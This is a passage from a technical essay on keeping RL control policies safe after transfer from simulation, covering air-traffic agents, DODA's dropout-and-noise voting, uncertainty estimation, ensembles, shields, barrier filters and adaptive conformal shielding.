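Here $\delta$ is the failure probability allowed in the simplified model, and $L$ now measures how strongly an error in tilt affects the drone's movement. The initial error is $e_0$, and $\alpha$ is the share of the error that persists from one step to the next. The limit on how much the commanded tilt changes over the flight is now $D$, and $\beta$ measures how much those changes add to the error.

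In the experiments, with $\delta = 0.025$, failures occurred only when the controller was both slow and poorly damped. With better controllers, the drone stayed safe for all 100 starting conditions. Developers can also compensate for a known mismatch by training to a stricter limit. For example, if the last term is 0.02 and they want a 95% chance of a safe flight, they can train for 97%.

Adapting the agent in a simulator can therefore prevent most of the harm when the simulator closely matches the target environment. Some harm will remain if the simulator is wrong in ways that affect safety, and developers need data from the target environment to find out whether it is. They can collect much of that data without putting the agent in control.

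### Delaying deployment

The third premise is hard to dispute, because a loss of separation in the first week is as bad for the people on board as one five years later. But if early failures matter as much as later ones, that may be a reason to leave the old system in place until the policy is safe.

Suppose the old system causes $f_{\text{old}}$ failures per episode and the fully adapted policy would cause $f_{\text{new}}$, which is lower. Switching now leads to $H$ failures over an adaptation period of $K$ episodes, when the old system would have caused $K f_{\text{old}}$. The switch makes up for the extra failures only after a further

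$$N = \frac{H - K f_{\text{old}}}{f_{\text{old}} - f_{\text{new}}}$$

episodes. Take the earlier rough estimate of 2,450 aircraft losing separation over 908 episodes, and suppose that the old system loses one aircraft per 1,000 episodes and the adapted policy loses none. Then $N$ is about 2.4 million episodes, or 73 million flights. In the magazine *Aerospace America*, Karp and Iannotta report that UK controllers handle up to 8,000 aircraft a day. At that rate, the switch would take about 25 years to pay off. A measure that prevented half of the failures during adaptation would reduce this to about 12 and a half years, which is still a poor reason to replace a working system.

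Developers can use the delay to test the agent. Karp and Iannotta describe a Bluebird trial planned for 2026 in which an agent receives live information about real flights but sends its instructions only to simulated aircraft in the digital twin. Human controllers direct the real aircraft. The trial would expose the agent to real traffic without putting anyone at risk, though the effects of its instructions would still be simulated.

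Such tests can find faults that have little to do with what the agent has learned. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, the NATS researcher Richard Cannon says Bluebird's agents failed their first attempt at exams taken by trainee controllers. He attributes this mainly to a lack of processing power. One agent had to reduce how far ahead it planned to keep up in real time, and then struggled with long-term planning.

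Another option is to let the agent advise a human controller, who makes the final decision. Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden suggest this for commercial aviation in the near term, and the Bluebird team also considers decision support more realistic than an autonomous controller in the short to medium term.

Delay is less attractive when the old system is dangerous, cannot cope or doesn't exist. NATS expects jet traffic to grow by 2% a year, which gives little reason to hurry because traffic would take 35 years to double. Air taxis, however, have no established system to fall back on. Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden simulated up to about 200 of them flying over New York at once. Operators could still delay the air taxi service itself, but then the public would go without it.

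Early protection is still useful after a long delay, because the agent must eventually take control for the first time, and tests in which it controlled nothing real cannot show exactly what will happen. But the argument only justifies protecting a policy that developers have already decided to deploy, not the decision to deploy it.

### False confidence, overcaution and existing safety nets

Guo and colleagues provide some evidence that an early measure can work. DODA reduced the number of aircraft lost by 24% to 96%, depending on the sector, though they say it is uncertain whether it would help outside separation assurance.

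Success in one setting can create false confidence. If a measure halves the failure rate and operators then double the time the agent spends in control, the total harm is unchanged. If they add traffic instead, the harm could increase. In Guo and colleagues' sector C, the unprotected network lost 4.3 of 30 aircraft at normal density and 11.2 of 30 when aircraft arrived about 60% more often. Since more aircraft also pass through each hour, hourly losses would be about four times as high. The increase was smaller in the other two sectors.

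A safety measure's effect may also depend on how many others use it. Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden use the risk ratio, which divides the probability of a near mid-air collision with a safety system by the probability without it. A ratio above 1 means the system makes these near collisions more likely. Their new policy achieved a ratio of 0.05 when at least 95% of aircraft used it, but it performed worse than the older D2MAV-A when 75% or fewer did. A ratio measured with full participation could therefore mislead an operator whose aircraft fly among others that don't use the policy.

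Overcaution is the main drawback of many measures. The SPiDR penalty can keep an agent away from safe situations that are hard to simulate. In practice, though, the four-legged robot walked about as well as before, and the car performed better because driving more slowly stopped it from overshooting the target. Aziz and Wei's results also suggest a modest loss of performance. Their two-layer network had 0.001 near mid-air collisions per episode, compared with 0.037 for the three-layer network, but its aircraft flew close to their preferred speed 65% of the time instead of 72%. These are different networks, so caution may not explain the whole gap.

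Guo and colleagues do not report how many extra speed changes or delays DODA caused, so their results do not establish that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Their tests with lighter traffic provide a possible standard of comparison. When aircraft arrived every 6 to 10 minutes instead of every 3 to 6, the unprotected network lost 2.6, 2.0 and 3.8 aircraft in the three sectors, roughly half as many as before. Limiting traffic is thus an immediate safety enhancement that needs no new software, but the sector then handles only a little over half as many aircraft. A more complicated measure should offer a better trade-off between safety and disruption.

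Existing safety nets reduce the benefit of any new measure. Airliners carry collision avoidance systems such as TCAS, which tells one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. Aziz and Wei name these systems as the backstop when speed changes fail. If TCAS prevents 95% of the collisions that a policy's mistakes would otherwise cause, a new measure that prevents those mistakes can avert at most the remaining 5%.

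However, if a backstop fails in a fixed share of emergencies, a transferred policy that causes 100 times as many emergencies as the old system will also cause 100 times as many collisions. TCAS also acts only once aircraft are dangerously close, so it does little to prevent the loss of separation. The existing safety net makes a new measure less valuable, but it is a poor reason to accept an unsafe policy.

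### When the argument holds

The argument is sound when a policy still falls short of the target's safety standard after varied training and practice in the best available simulator, but there is a good reason to put it in control anyway. The reason might be that the old system is more dangerous, or that no old system exists and the service is worth having. There is no such reason for the London airspace in the Bluebird trials, where human controllers already do the job, so keeping them in charge is better for now.

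The measure must also reduce failures under the agent's operating conditions, including while its weights are changing. Operators must not use the added protection to justify more traffic or an earlier start. Finally, the harm it prevents, beyond what existing safety nets would prevent, must outweigh its drawbacks. This balance changes as the policy improves. A measure that prevents half of all failures saves 2.7 aircraft per episode when the policy loses 5.4, but only 0.05 when it loses 0.1. If its drawbacks stay the same, it can be worth using at the start of adaptation but not at the end.

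## Making a trained policy safer without retraining

Guo and colleagues attach a module called DODA (dropout and data augmentation) to a trained network, D2MAV-A. DODA leaves the network's weights alone and changes only how its outputs become an action. D2MAV-A normally runs once per decision. With DODA, it runs on several altered versions of the traffic input, each time with some of its units switched off, and a vote across these runs decides the action.

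### How DODA chooses an action

The state is a list of numbers, such as speeds and distances, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. DODA makes $m = 5$ noisy copies of it:

$$\hat{s}_j = \text{clip}(s + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim U(-0.1,\ 0.1)$$

The noise $\epsilon_j$ takes any value between −0.1 and 0.1 with equal probability, and the clip function raises anything below 0 to 0 and lowers anything above 1 to 1. If 1 stands for 100 nautical miles, the noise can shift an aircraft by up to 10 nautical miles, more than three times the minimum separation.

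The network then runs $n = 5$ times on each copy. In every run, DODA switches off each unit in two hidden layers with probability 0.2. Brittain and colleagues gave these layers 256 units each, so about 51 units per layer are off at a time, in a different random pattern for each run. If $a_j^i$ is the action from run $i$ on copy $j$, the share of runs that chose action $a$ is

$$p_j(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[a_j^i = a]$$

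where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. DODA draws one action $a_j$ at random from each $p_j$, and the action with the most votes wins:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a]$$

Here is one decision with invented numbers:

| Noisy copy | Runs for "slow down" | Runs for "hold" | Runs for "speed up" | Action drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Slow down |
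| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Hold |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Slow down |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Hold |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Slow down |

The aircraft slows down because that action wins by three votes to two. The result depends partly on chance, since slowing down would get at least three votes in about 86% of draws with the same 25 runs. Five votes can also split two, two and one, and the paper gives no rule for breaking that tie.

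Each decision takes 25 runs instead of one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that repeated runs are slow on hardware that cannot do them in parallel, but 12 seconds is plenty of time for a network this small.

Most of the runs are redundant. Picking one of five independent outputs at random gives each action the same probability as running the network once, so DODA, as the paper describes it, should behave the same with one run per copy, or 5 runs in total. The other 20 would matter only if DODA used all the outputs, for instance by counting them together. In the example, that count would be 17 for slowing down, 6 for holding and 2 for speeding up, a much clearer result than three to two.

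### Dropout as a sample of model uncertainty

Dropout switches off random units during training to stop a network from relying too heavily on a few of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that leaving it on lets them estimate the network's uncertainty from how much its predictions vary when it processes the same input repeatedly.

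Their argument starts from Bayesian statistics. Many different sets of weights could fit the training data about equally well, so a prediction should average over all of them, in proportion to how plausible each one is:

$$p(y|x, D) = \int p(y|x, w)\, p(w|D)\, dw$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $w$ the weights and $D$ the training data. Model uncertainty is high for an input when plausible weights give different outputs. Nobody can compute this integral for a large network, but Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout approximately fits a distribution over weights, so each random pattern of switched-off units is a sample from that distribution. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times with different patterns and uses the average output as the prediction and the spread as a measure of model uncertainty.

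In one test, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then had them predict a value far outside the period covered by the data. The ordinary network predicted a nonsensical value with no sign of uncertainty. The average prediction under Monte Carlo dropout was also nonsensical, but the outputs were widely spread, so a user could tell not to trust it. Gal and Ghahramani suggest passing such cases to a person.

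DODA doesn't use that warning. It issues a speed command whether the vote is unanimous or nearly tied, so it relies on the combined output being right, and that output failed in the carbon dioxide test.

Critics also doubt that the spread measures model uncertainty. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained small networks on points from a known curve, leaving a gap in the middle. The uncertainty estimates from two standard Bayesian methods rose inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, as they should, but the spread from dropout stayed about the same everywhere. These were toy problems, and the researchers want more experiments before anyone rejects the method. But if the result carries over to policies, dropout would give little sign that an aircraft had entered an unfamiliar sector.

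Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that duplicating the training data leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. An agent that had seen the same encounter a thousand times would be no more certain than one that had seen it once. They admit that the example is somewhat contrived, since real experience never repeats exactly. The property is still undesirable in an adapting agent, whose model uncertainty ought to shrink as it gains experience.

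In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) raise a more theoretical objection. A model with ten weights has only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ dropout patterns. In their example, none of these matched the true model, so MC dropout gave it a probability of zero. They call the method "essentially non-Bayesian". The objection matters less in practice, because any finite collection of networks has the same defect and can still be useful.

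If D2MAV-A was trained without dropout, that is a further problem, because Gal and Ghahramani's result assumes a network trained with dropout before every layer of weights. Guo and colleagues add dropout to two layers and do not say clearly whether it was on during training, though they describe DODA as suitable for any pre-trained network.

Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, studied dropout that developers add only after training. They argue that the network's errors then grow quickly as the dropout rate rises, while a very low rate makes its predictions vary too little to be informative. They therefore keep the rate low and multiply the spread of the predictions by a correction factor calculated from the network's errors on known examples. This correction cannot help DODA, because DODA counts actions and does not use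 the size of the spread.

The rate is also hard to set. *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2019) chooses it after training by comparing predictions with correct answers. Air traffic has no list of correct speed commands, so developers would have to choose the rate by testing how it affects safety in simulation.

### Results in unfamiliar sectors

The simulation results matter more than the theory behind the module, because a module can work even if its theory is doubtful. Guo and colleagues tested DODA in cases B, C and D, the three sectors where the network trained in case A was unsafe. They report averages over 50 simulations of 30 aircraft each. The last two columns convert their scores into the number of aircraft that lost separation.

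| Sector and traffic | Score without DODA | Score with DODA | Aircraft lost per episode | Share of losses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, normal | 24.60 | 27.60 | 5.40 → 2.40 | 56% |
| C, normal | 25.69 | 29.81 | 4.31 → 0.19 | 96% |
| D, normal | 23.48 | 25.05 | 6.52 → 4.95 | 24% |
| B, dense | 22.60 | 26.40 | 7.40 → 3.60 | 51% |
| C, dense | 18.80 | 29.20 | 11.20 → 0.80 | 93% |
| D, dense | 20.87 | 24.40 | 9.13 → 5.60 | 39% |
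| B, light | 27.40 | 27.83 | 2.60 → 2.17 | 17% |
| C, light | 28.00 | 30.00 | 2.00 → 0.00 | 100% |
| D, light | 26.17 | 26.80 | 3.83 → 3.20 | 16% |

DODA performed well in case C, preventing more than ten losses of separation per episode in dense traffic. In case D, however, about one aircraft in six still lost separation in normal traffic.

Case B shows how far DODA falls short of full adaptation. Guo and colleagues took that sector from the earlier D2MAV-A paper, where networks trained directly in each sector lost at most 0.01 aircraft per episode. Safe speed commands therefore exist for nearly all the traffic in case B, but DODA closed only a little over half of the gap to those networks. Thinning the traffic reduced losses with DODA only from 2.40 to 2.17. The remaining failures are probably mistakes that the network makes consistently.

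A vote cannot correct consistent mistakes. Suppose that, in a given state, each of the five votes is right with probability $q$, and that all the wrong votes go to the same action. The right action wins with probability

$$10q^3(1-q)^2 + 5q^4(1-q) + q^5$$

This is 0.84 when $q = 0.7$, so voting helps, but only 0.32 when $q = 0.4$, so voting makes the policy worse. DODA does not independently check whether the winning command is safe, so it does not guarantee safety.

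### Which part of DODA does the work

Guo and colleagues also tested each half of the module alone. These are the aircraft lost per episode in normal traffic:

| Version | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 5.40 | 4.31 | 6.52 |
| Noisy copies only | 1.40 | 0.07 | 4.60 |
| Dropout only | 2.79 | 0.00 | 3.80 |
| Full DODA | 2.40 | 0.19 | 4.95 |

Noise alone beat the full module in all three sectors, and dropout alone beat it in C and D. Combining them didn't help, which is more important than the paper's correct observation that neither clearly dominates the other.

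Some of these differences may be due to chance, and the paper doesn't report how much its scores varied. As a rough guide, the scores of aircraft flying at random speeds in Brittain and colleagues' tests had a standard deviation of about 3. If Guo and colleagues' scores varied as much, the difference between two averages of 50 simulations would have a standard error of about $3\sqrt{2/50} = 0.6$. DODA's gains over the bare network in normal traffic are 3.0, 4.1 and 1.6 aircraft, so they are probably real. The gaps between DODA and its two halves are all below 1.2 and could easily be noise, as could DODA's small gains in light traffic in B and D.

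The reported numbers also contain a small discrepancy. An average of 50 whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.02, but eight of the paper's 24 averages, including 25.69, are not, so some of them must come from a different number of simulations.

It is unclear why either half works. The noisy copies are meant to protect against errors in sensing and communication, but the paper describes no such errors in its tests, and BlueSky supplies exact positions. The benefit may come from smoothing. If the network gives a strange command in a narrow range of states, most noisy copies of a state in that range will fall outside it, and their commands will outvote the strange one. The vote itself may also explain the benefit. If the bare network draws its commands at random from its probabilities, as in training, a vote of five would make its preferred command more likely even without noise.

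The success of dropout alone is harder to explain. Without the vote, DODA draws one action from five runs, which is equivalent to running the network once with a fifth of its units off. The benefit therefore cannot come from averaging or from measuring uncertainty. Randomness may instead help the aircraft coordinate. Two aircraft with identical networks may approach a crossing in almost identical situations and both slow down, which leaves them still in conflict. Random differences could lead one to slow down while the other does not.

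Two more tests would help to settle this, one of a vote of five without noise and one of random changes to the commands without dropout. Until someone runs them, developers trying this approach should probably start with the noisy copies alone, which are simpler and did at least as well.

### Using the vote while the agent learns

The tests of DODA used only frozen weights, so any benefit during adaptation is an inference. There are also reasons to expect the vote to interfere with learning.

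Voting would suppress exploration. If a command has a 10% chance of getting each vote, it has less than a 1% chance of getting at least three of five. That should prevent some accidents, but the agent would rarely find out whether its less favoured commands were better. Adaptation could then take long enough to cancel the benefit.

The vote would also distort the training data. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm behind D2MAV-A, compares how likely each action was before and after an update:

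$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}$$

This assumes that the old policy chose the actions. With DODA attached, the vote chooses them instead, and its probabilities differ from the old policy's. Developers could estimate the vote's probabilities and correct for the difference, or they could train a copy of the network in simulation while the protected version controls the aircraft. Either approach would need its own tests.

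### Worst-case errors instead of random ones

The group later turned to explaining a separation network's decisions in a 2022 paper by Guo and Wei, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists. In 2026, Wei returned to state uncertainty, working on small delivery drones, which rely on satellite positions that buildings or hostile signals can corrupt.

Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, retrained the policy on deliberately misleading observations. They changed each number in the state $S$ by the largest error they considered plausible, in whichever direction most reduced the network's estimate of the state's value $V$:

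$$\tilde{S} = S - \kappa \odot \text{sign}(\nabla V(S))$$

The operator $\odot$ multiplies the two lists item by item. The maximum errors $\kappa$ included 60 metres in each position coordinate and 2 metres per second in speed. The retrained policy had almost no near mid-air collisions (approaches within 100 metres) until about 35% of observations were corrupted, while the ordinary policy began to fail at about 25%. At 95%, the retrained policy had roughly 5 near mid-air collisions per episode, compared with 18 for the ordinary policy.

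This is an alternative to DODA for developers who can retrain. Zongo and colleagues did not compare their policy with one trained on ordinary noise, so their results do not show that training on worst-case errors is better than training on random ones.

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* applies a similar idea without retraining. Before each decision, a filter finds the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the drone's uncertain observations and gives that to the policy instead. With the best setting, each pair of drones appears up to 84 metres closer together than observed, and closing faster. DODA's random noise makes other aircraft look farther away as often as nearer, but the filter always makes traffic look more dangerous, so a policy that has learned to slow down for close traffic will do so sooner.

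Across all the levels of signal degradation tested, the filter reduced near collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode, but when the signal was perfect, they rose from 0.02 to 0.08. The size of that increase is uncertain because it amounts to only about six more events in 100 episodes, but it could matter because signals are usually good. At a moderate level of degradation, the filter prevented 0.17 near collisions per episode. If it adds 0.06 when the signal is perfect, running it all the time would cause more near collisions than it prevented once more than about 74% of episodes had a perfect signal. Operators would do better to switch it on only when they have reason to distrust the signal.

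The filter also depends on the policy reacting sensibly to the altered observations. The drones flew in the same kind of airspace they had trained in, so the results cover bad observations but not unfamiliar sectors.

### Ensembles and unfamiliar states

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task, starting from different random weights. Training pushes the networks towards similar outputs in familiar states, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere, so disagreement can indicate that a state is unfamiliar. Djupskås and colleagues found some support for this in their toy problems. When they combined dropout networks trained from different starting weights, the spread of outputs widened where data was missing.

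*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a standard measure of disagreement for networks that predict what the environment will do next. The same formula works for a policy with numerical actions. If network $m$ of $M$ recommends $f_m(s)$, and $\mu(s)$ is the average recommendation, then the disagreement is

$$u(s) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\| f_m(s) - \mu(s)\right\|^2$$

Suppose five networks recommend speed changes of −10, −9, −11, −10 and −10 knots at a familiar crossing. The average is −10 and the disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.4. At an unfamiliar crossing they recommend −20, 0, +10, −15 and +5. The average is −4 and the disagreement is 134.

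The second average, slowing by 4 knots, is a poor command. Some networks would let the other aircraft pass first and others would go ahead of it, but the average does neither. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026), a system for a chemistry robot, averages its networks' actions in this way, so it also needs to use their disagreement as a warning. The paper presents the link between disagreement and error as a hypothesis. D2MAV-A chooses among three commands, so an ensemble of such networks could vote instead of averaging. As with DODA, the vote would still be wrong whenever most of the networks were wrong.

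The networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. Osband and colleagues give the example of an agent that has never received a reward. Every network may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states that none of them has seen. Their remedy adds a different fixed random function to each network's output. Training teaches each network to cancel out its random function where there is data, but elsewhere the random functions remain and the networks disagree. They prove that this gives the exact Bayesian uncertainty for simple linear models. Unlike the spread from dropout, the disagreement also shrinks as data accumulates, which makes it better suited to an agent that is adapting.

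The main drawback is that developers have to train an ensemble before the transfer. Five networks would need about 345,000 training episodes if each needed as many as D2MAV-A did before the 2020 transfer experiment. This is feasible in a simulator, but not for an operator who receives a single finished network. DODA's main advantage is that such an operator can still use it.

An operator who has the network's training data can directly measure how unfamiliar the current state is by calculating its distance from the nearest state in the data. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) uses either this distance or ensemble disagreement to decide where an agent should learn corrections to an existing policy. At first, the agent explores only in states where the policy is uncertain and leaves the policy unchanged elsewhere.

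Several systems from 2026 use uncertainty to decide when the policy should not be in control. *SEVI* (2026) is designed for robots that are still learning in the real world. It replaces an action when either the predicted risk or the model uncertainty is too high, and a recovery policy trained on human demonstrations takes over until the robot's own proposed actions are acceptable again. *PROOF* (2026) trains a walking robot to manage without its camera when the images are unfamiliar. Its developers found that an on-off signal can flip back and forth near the threshold and disturb the robot's movement, a problem that applies to any such switch.

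The threshold is hard to set for a new environment. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), which concerns an agent that runs a local power network, sets it from a sample of critical states that the agent did not train on. If the developers accept missing 5% of critical states and have 200 examples, they choose the threshold that leaves about 10 below it. A conventional optimiser takes over in states above the threshold.

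The 5% figure holds for the sample and similar conditions. After a transfer, the networks might disagree about nearly everything, leaving the fallback in control most of the time, or they might all share a mistake from the source environment, in which case the fallback would never start.

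## Overriding unsafe actions: shields, safety filters and backup controllers

Engineers can predict where a proposed action leads and override it if the result would be unsafe, instead of measuring uncertainty. This check uses a separate model of the environment, so it can catch mistakes even when the policy is fully confident. Safety then depends on whether that model is accurate in the target environment.

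### Three ways to override an action

Formally, a shield is a map from each state to a set of permitted actions. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this set as $\nabla(s)$. The shielded policy is

$$\pi_\nabla(s) = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } \pi(s) \in \nabla(s) \\ \text{some other action in } \nabla(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

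The first line means the shield changes the policy's choice only when necessary. The designers decide how to pick the replacement. Brorholt and colleagues' agent takes the permitted action with the highest estimated value.

A shield has to look beyond the next state, because a car can still be on the road and already be going too fast for the next bend. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) therefore treats the problem as a game against the environment, in which an action is permitted only if the agent can stay safe forever afterwards, whatever the environment does. This would be too strict for air traffic, where hardly any state is safe if the other aircraft might do anything, so a practical shield has to assume something about how they will fly.

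A control barrier function $h$ reduces safety to one number, which is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A filter based on it requires that

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t)$$

where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\eta = 0.5$, the safety margin can at most halve in one step, so it never drops below zero. If the policy's action breaks this rule, the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies it.

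The Simplex design, a form of run-time assurance, switches to a backup controller instead. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) cites Simplex papers from the 1990s, including one on safely upgrading control software while the system runs. In *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), a monitor predicts the state one step ahead and passes the policy's action only if that state is safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) calls an action unrecoverable if it could lead within one step to a state where the backup controller can no longer guarantee safety.

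Suppose a warehouse robot must stay at least 1 metre from a wall. It is 2 metres away, can change speed instantly, and chooses a new speed every half second. Its policy proposes 2.4 metres per second, which would take it to within 0.8 metres. The three methods respond differently:

- A shield that offers speeds of 0, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4 metres per second blocks only the last. The robot might then choose 1.6.
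- A barrier filter with $\eta = 0.5$, where $h$ is the distance to the wall minus 1 metre, lets the robot advance half a metre. It reduces the speed to 1 metre per second.
- A Simplex monitor hands over to the backup controller, which might simply stop the robot.

The barrier filter would also have slowed a robot that proposed 1.6 metres per second, even though its next position would have been safe.

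Each method has practical drawbacks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that barrier filters can chatter (switch rapidly back and forth) and must solve an optimisation problem while the system runs. It favours Simplex where computing power and time are short. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a shield that steps in only at the last moment can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck there. Their shield looks several steps ahead. If the policy would become unsafe within that horizon, the agent simulates the alternatives with the shield active and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. They tested this only in gridworlds, which are simple environments made of squares.

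### Why a shield built for the source can fail

All three methods need information about the target environment:

| Method | What engineers must know | How a transfer can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | Which actions can lead to unsafe states | An action on the permitted list is now dangerous |
| Barrier filter | How the state responds to each action, and how large the model's errors are | The correction is too small |
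| Simplex | The states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe | The switch comes too late, or the backup controller fails |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes the main downside of shielding as its need for at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

A car that travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so a shield that starts braking 30 metres from an obstacle leaves a margin of 5 metres. On a wet road where the car brakes only half as hard, it needs 50 metres. With the same shield, it would hit the obstacle at 12.6 metres per second, or about 45 kilometres per hour.

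Xiao, He and colleagues (2023) provide experimental evidence of this problem in *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*. They used barrier filters to keep a simulated pendulum upright in wind while a controller applied random actions. Filters with models trained in one wind direction were reliable only for certain directions. Training a single model on many directions did not solve the problem either, because the model could not identify the current wind direction.

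A change of layout is easier to handle. An A320 responds to a speed command in much the same way in every sector, so a shield based on aircraft positions and performance should still be valid when the routes change. This is an advantage over a network trained on one sector's routes. But a shield that relies on assumptions about traffic patterns would need checking, and a wrong position report can cause any shield to allow an unsafe action or block a safe one.

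In the aircraft task, a barrier function is also hard to choose because speed changes take effect slowly. Suppose two aircraft are approaching the same crossing at right angles, each at 450 knots and 3.5 nautical miles away. They are about 5 nautical miles apart, so a barrier function defined as distance minus 3 equals about 2, which counts as safe. Twelve seconds later they are less than 3 nautical miles apart, and no ordinary speed change could have prevented it. A valid barrier function must therefore already be negative at the starting positions. Rabiei and colleagues say that such functions are hard to construct for complex systems, partly because of limits on what the controls can do.

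### Adaptive shielding, step by step

One solution is to let the shield's model adjust to the target environment. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, studied simulated robots whose mass, friction and other physical properties changed between episodes. The agent was not told these hidden parameters. At each step, the system works as follows:

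1. It infers the dynamics from recent transitions. The model predicts the next state as a weighted sum, $\hat{s}_{t+1} = \sum_i b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t)$. The functions $g_i$ are neural networks trained beforehand on 1,000 episodes. Only the weights $b_i$ change, and a quick least-squares calculation finds the ones that best fit the recent data. The policy also receives these weights as input.
2. It checks whether the robot is near danger. If not, the policy acts directly.
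3. Near danger, it draws several candidate actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each.
4. It calculates the safety margin $\nu$ in each predicted state, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle beyond the required minimum, and subtracts an allowance for prediction errors:

$$\text{score}(a) = \nu(\hat{s}_{t+1}) - 2L\,\Gamma_t$$

5. It picks at random among the safest few candidates with a positive score. If there are none, it takes the candidate with the highest score.

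Here $\Gamma_t$ is the allowance for error in the predicted state, and $L$ is how much the margin can change per unit of error. The factor of 2 accounts for possible errors in the predicted positions of both the robot and the obstacle. Suppose three actions have predicted margins of 30, 12 and 5 centimetres, $L$ is 1 and $\Gamma_t$ is 4 centimetres. The scores are 22, 4 and −3, so the shield rejects the third action even though its predicted outcome is safe.

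The allowance comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets an error margin from past errors. With $t$ past errors and an accepted failure probability $\delta$, the margin is the $q$-th smallest error, where

$$q = \lceil (t+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Kwon and colleagues set $\delta$ at 2%. After 100 predictions, $q$ is 99, so the margin is the second-largest error so far. A new error will exceed it with a probability of at most 2%, provided that past and future errors are interchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

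That condition usually fails for a moving robot, because its past actions affect the states it meets next. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version, which adjusts the margin as new errors arrive. This version also needs data before it can start, so they collect errors for the first 100 steps of every episode without applying the margin. As a result, protection is weakest just after the robot enters a new environment. The formula requires more past errors for a lower failure probability, at least 49 for 2% and at least 999 for 0.1%.

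The method also differs slightly from a formal shield. Near danger, it picks among the safest candidates even if the policy's original choice would have passed. Because all candidates come from the policy, it can miss a safe action that the policy rarely chooses. If safe actions have a combined probability of 5%, ten candidates will include none of them about 60% of the time.

### What the bound guarantees

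Kwon and colleagues prove a limit on the cost rate, which is the long-run share of steps that are unsafe. Let $\bar\epsilon$ be the long-run share of steps at which the shield can find no action with a positive score. In the worst case, all of those steps are unsafe. At the remaining steps, an unsafe result requires a prediction error larger than the margin, which has a probability of at most $\delta$. The cost rate is therefore at most

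$$\bar\epsilon + \delta(1-\bar\epsilon) = \delta + \bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$$

If a safe action is always available and $\delta$ is 2%, the limit is 2%, or 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. If the shield finds no safe action at 5% of steps, the limit rises to $0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98 = 6.9\%$, or 69 steps. Nobody knows this fraction, $\bar\epsilon$, before deployment in a new environment, so the theorem can't give a fixed safety level by then.

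Even the 2% limit would be far too loose for aircraft, because an aircraft that makes 50 decisions in ten minutes could lose separation once in that time, on average.

### Tests outside the training range

During training, Kwon and colleagues multiplied each physical property by a random factor between 0.3 and 1.7. They then tested the finished policies with factors from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles. Two types of robot each performed four tasks, such as reaching a goal or pushing an object. The comparison algorithms received the true physical properties, but the shielded agent had to infer them.

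The full method combines the shield with a training penalty for actions that lead to high long-term costs. It consistently came close to the best combination of high return and low cost rate. Some other algorithms were about as safe but performed worse on their tasks. The shield without the training penalty also did well, which matters to an operator who cannot retrain the policy.

The results within the training range are less clear. In the task where the car-like robot has to reach a goal, the full method's cost rate ranged from 1.84% to 2.65%, depending on how many candidates the shield drew, compared with 2.23% for RCPO, an unshielded algorithm. The method can exceed 2%, and drawing more candidates did not reliably lower the rate. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to large prediction errors, which can make the scores misleading.

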